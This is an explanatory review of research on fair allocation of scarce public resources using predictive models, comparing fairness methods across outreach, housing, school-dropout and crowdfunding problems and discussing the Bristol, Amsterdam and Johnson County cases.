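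Far more students need help than there are places. El Salvador's yearly cohorts have about 300,000 students, and about a quarter don't return. Even a list of 10,000 with no mistakes would reach only about 13% of those who don't return, so with equal recall, such students in every group would have the same small chance of help.

### Training on past years and testing on later ones

Most of the benchmarks so far split their data at random, which mixes past and future cases. An agency has only past cases when it makes its list, so the researchers imitated that:

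1. They trained a large set of candidate models on one cohort, for example one school year.
2. They used a later cohort to pick a model and to work out how many of the k places each group needed for equal recall.
3. They retrained the model on that second cohort, then applied it and the planned numbers of places to a third, still later cohort.
4. They moved all three cohorts forward in time and repeated the test, ending with ten test cohorts for outreach and crowdfunding, nine for housing and five for schools.

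They left enough time between cohorts for the outcomes to become known, so the model used no information from the future. To divide the places in step 2, they calculated, for each person in a group's ranking, the share of the group's positive cases found up to that point. They then merged the groups' rankings in order of that share and took the first k people. They carried forward the number of places per group rather than the score cut-offs, because scores drift over time and a fixed cut-off could make the list too long or too short.

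### Which methods closed the gap

Models chosen only for precision had large gaps in recall between groups in all four problems. Rodolfa and colleagues reported that the favoured group's advantage in recall was between 50% and 250%, while Lamba and colleagues reported 30% to 100%. The two papers used slightly different sets of candidate models, which may explain part of the difference. The table gives the results of the wider comparison.

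| Method | Recall gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the sensitive attribute | Smaller in two problems, unchanged in one, slightly larger in one | Moderate loss on school dropout |
| Resampling the training data, in six ways | Often smaller in two problems, never closed in the other two | Varied |
| Zafar's constraint during training | Slightly smaller in three problems, larger in one | No consistent pattern |
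| Picking a fairer model from the candidates | Closed for crowdfunding, 1.27 left for outreach, no improvement for housing | Nearly half lost for crowdfunding |
| A different model for each group, with group-specific thresholds | Smaller in all four | Little or no loss, except for housing when each group's model trained only on that group |
| Group-specific thresholds on one model | Closed in most cases, smaller in all four | Negligible loss |

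Only the two approaches with group-specific thresholds worked on every problem. Choosing a separate model for each group gave no further benefit, and when Lamba and colleagues combined such models under a single threshold, the improvement disappeared. Adding group-specific thresholds to the methods that had failed closed the remaining gaps but gave no better precision than thresholds alone.

In all four problems, Rodolfa and colleagues found that thresholds changed precision by no more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. Their t-tests gave p-values between 0.47 and 0.84, but with only five to ten cohorts per problem, the size of the change is better evidence than the p-values. In an earlier test on one outreach cohort, they adjusted every candidate model, and precision fell by 0.06 percentage points on average.

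The outreach data also allowed a comparison of three groups. Before adjustment, recall for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people, and afterwards it was about equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Separate models did worse for this group than a single adjusted model, probably because the model that scores best on a small group often does so by chance. When the researchers resampled the data to enlarge the group, the two approaches performed equally well once Hispanic people made up more than 20%.

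### Why a fixed list can be fair at little cost

Suppose an agency can contact 100 people, and 100 people in each of two groups will return to jail. It first selects the people with the highest scores, then moves ten places from group A to group B.

| List | Places (A / B) | Returners found (A / B) | Recall ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60 / 40 | 45 / 30 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
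| After moving ten places | 50 / 50 | 38 / 36 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

Seven of the ten people who lose their places in A would have returned to jail, compared with six of the ten who gain places in B, so the agency finds one fewer returner. The loss is the number of places moved times the difference in return rates between the people who leave the list and those who join it. If the scores are accurate, the last person above a common cut-off in A and the first person below it in B are about equally likely to return, so the first swaps cause almost no loss. The loss per swap grows as the two groups' cut-offs move apart.

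A longer list can be harder to adjust. Suppose the agency can contact many more people and finds 80 returners in A and 62 in B. People near the cut-off are now unlikely to return. Say 20% of those who would leave the list in A are returners, and 10% of those who would join it in B. To equalize recall, the agency must move 60 places from A to B, and it then finds 68 returners in each group. It loses six of its 142 returners, or 4%, compared with one of 75 on the short list.

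Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. They expect a larger trade-off where resources are less scarce or where the model predicts much better for one group than for the other. But when they varied the length of the outreach list, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every length they tried.

### How far the results travel

Four problems from one research group, three of them confidential, are limited evidence. The same group's earlier study, *Case Study* (Rodolfa 2020), concerned social services for people in Los Angeles whom prosecutors might otherwise charge again. There too, thresholds made the list fairer with only a small loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt provide better support because they reached a similar conclusion with different data and a different fairness measure.

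The comparison also put in-processing methods at a disadvantage. The only one tested was Zafar's, which equalises error rates at the classifier's own decision boundary. An agency that takes the top 500 scores uses a different cutoff, where the constraint doesn't apply. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge this and don't blame the method. They left out Fairlearn's methods because these return only yes-or-no decisions, and choosing k people at random from the "yes" group had performed badly. They knew of no in-processing method designed to select a fixed number of people, so the results give agencies reason to be wary of the existing methods, but don't show that enforcing fairness during training can't work.

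Equal recall is also unusually easy to achieve. Recall can only rise as a list gets longer, so, apart from ties, there is one way to divide a given number of places between groups that equalises recall. Precision can rise or fall, and an agency that wanted equal precision, or equality on several measures at once, would not be guaranteed such a division.

The recorded outcomes are incomplete too. San José can record a violation only where an inspector has been, and the city sends inspectors more often to buildings it already considers risky. Blum and Stangl's theorem suggests that violations missing at random would do little harm, but it is more serious if they are missing from buildings the city rates as safe. A model trained on the records may then rank the dangerous buildings in that group too low, and the mistake would not show up in the test results. Johnson County's records cover only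 its own jail, and bookings, like the rearrests in COMPAS, depend partly on the police. Equal recall for jail bookings therefore doesn't guarantee equal recall for people who need mental health care.

### Failures in Bristol and Amsterdam

In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce unfairness in models that predict crime rates in Bristol's wards, the city's electoral districts. They compared prediction errors between wards with high and low shares of a racial or religious group. They applied four fairness methods, all of which change or reweight the training data, to four types of model. They trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on data from 2022, then repeated the experiment with a random split.

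Bo and colleagues' main table covers four population groups, which gives 64 combinations for each split. They counted a method as effective if it cut the gap in errors by more than 25%, which happened three times on the split by year and six times on the random split. Some attempts widened the gap. For the share of Chinese residents, adding noise to a neural network's training data raised the gap on the later year from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

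Bo and colleagues attribute the failures largely to changes over time. In 2018 the government changed who qualified for free school meals, one of the model's inputs. Crime fell during the Covid lockdowns, and the census figures on race and religion are up to a decade old. These changes would make any model's future errors harder to predict. But the methods also failed in 58 of 64 combinations on the random split, which mixes past and future data, so change over time can't be the main reason. A city has few wards, so the scores are noisy, and the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

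The Bristol study doesn't contradict the results on thresholds, because it didn't test thresholds and its task was to predict a number, not to select people. Like Lamba and colleagues, it found that changing the training data is unreliable. It also found that removing race and religion from the inputs hardly changed the largest gaps.

Amsterdam provides rarer evidence because the city used a fairness method in a live system. Its model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents and had the city run tests on its data. The city wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be equal across groups. In a trial without consequences for applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training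 data, and the difference nearly disappeared on the test data.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was barely better than the old process at finding faulty applications, and it led to more investigations than before, although the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved the project that November.

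The training data may explain part of this. They came only from past investigations, and over half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while the old process flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A threshold that suited the training cases was therefore too low for welfare recipients as a whole. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have fixed the reversed bias. The pilot was also short, so chance may have contributed.

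Amsterdam's choice of fairness measure also mattered. Its original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. Reweighting narrowed the first difference and widened the second. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

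### Health, credit and hiring

Recent results in health are similarly inconsistent. *FairSelect* (2026), which compares fairness methods at several stages of clinical modelling, concludes that no single approach suits every case. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) describes a study by Yoon and Kwak of models that predict deaths in hospital. Correcting for either race or gender also affected fairness on the other, and the conclusions changed with the fairness measure. Neither study uses a list of fixed length, so they don't test whether thresholds reduce precision only slightly when hospital places are limited.

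Lenders can usually approve more or fewer people, so a fairness rule affects their profit. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2022 benchmark on credit data in which the choice of fairness definition markedly changed both profit and the number of people who got credit. The choice would not change the number of people helped by an agency with 500 places, because it always helps 500.

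Even research on allocating limited resources often relies on commercial data. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) studies this problem mainly with records of customers who might cancel a contract. In hiring, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender fairness of matching by recruiters, an AI system, and the two together, and notes that such comparisons are scarce.

### After the model has made its list

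All these results are limited by how little evidence there is on people and models working together, since staff rarely follow a list exactly. In Amsterdam, an employee checked each application the model flagged, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. If outreach workers in Johnson County skipped a tenth of the names in one group and a third in the other, a list with equal recall would no longer give the two groups equal chances of help.

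The changes a rejected borrower must make to be approved next time can be harder for one group than for another. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tested three ways of reweighting or resampling training data on five credit datasets. Making approval rates or true positive rates fairer did not reliably make the difficulty of these changes more equal between groups. Resampling cases near the decision boundary did better than the other two methods.

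The best evidence on people who do get a place comes from Johnson County. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020. Each month the county's team tried to contact 100 people across three risk levels, and the researchers compared them with a control group. These are the results for the highest-risk level over the following year.

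| Outcome | Control group | Effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use the services. Its effect on jail bookings, the outcome the model predicts, is uncertain. With a standard error of 4.5 points, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. The trial was small, although its exact size is unclear because the text gives 3,221 participants but the counts in a table add up to 1,523. The pandemic also cut monthly jail bookings by about 40%.

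The model predicts who will return to jail, not who will benefit from a phone call. In the trial, outreach had its largest and most consistent effects on the people at highest risk, but the published results don't break down the effects on these people by race. If outreach helped white people twice as much as Black people, a list with equal recall for both groups would still lead to unequal benefits, and detecting that difference would take a far larger trial. The researchers had not yet used group-specific thresholds to choose whom to contact, but planned to add them before the county adopted the system permanently.
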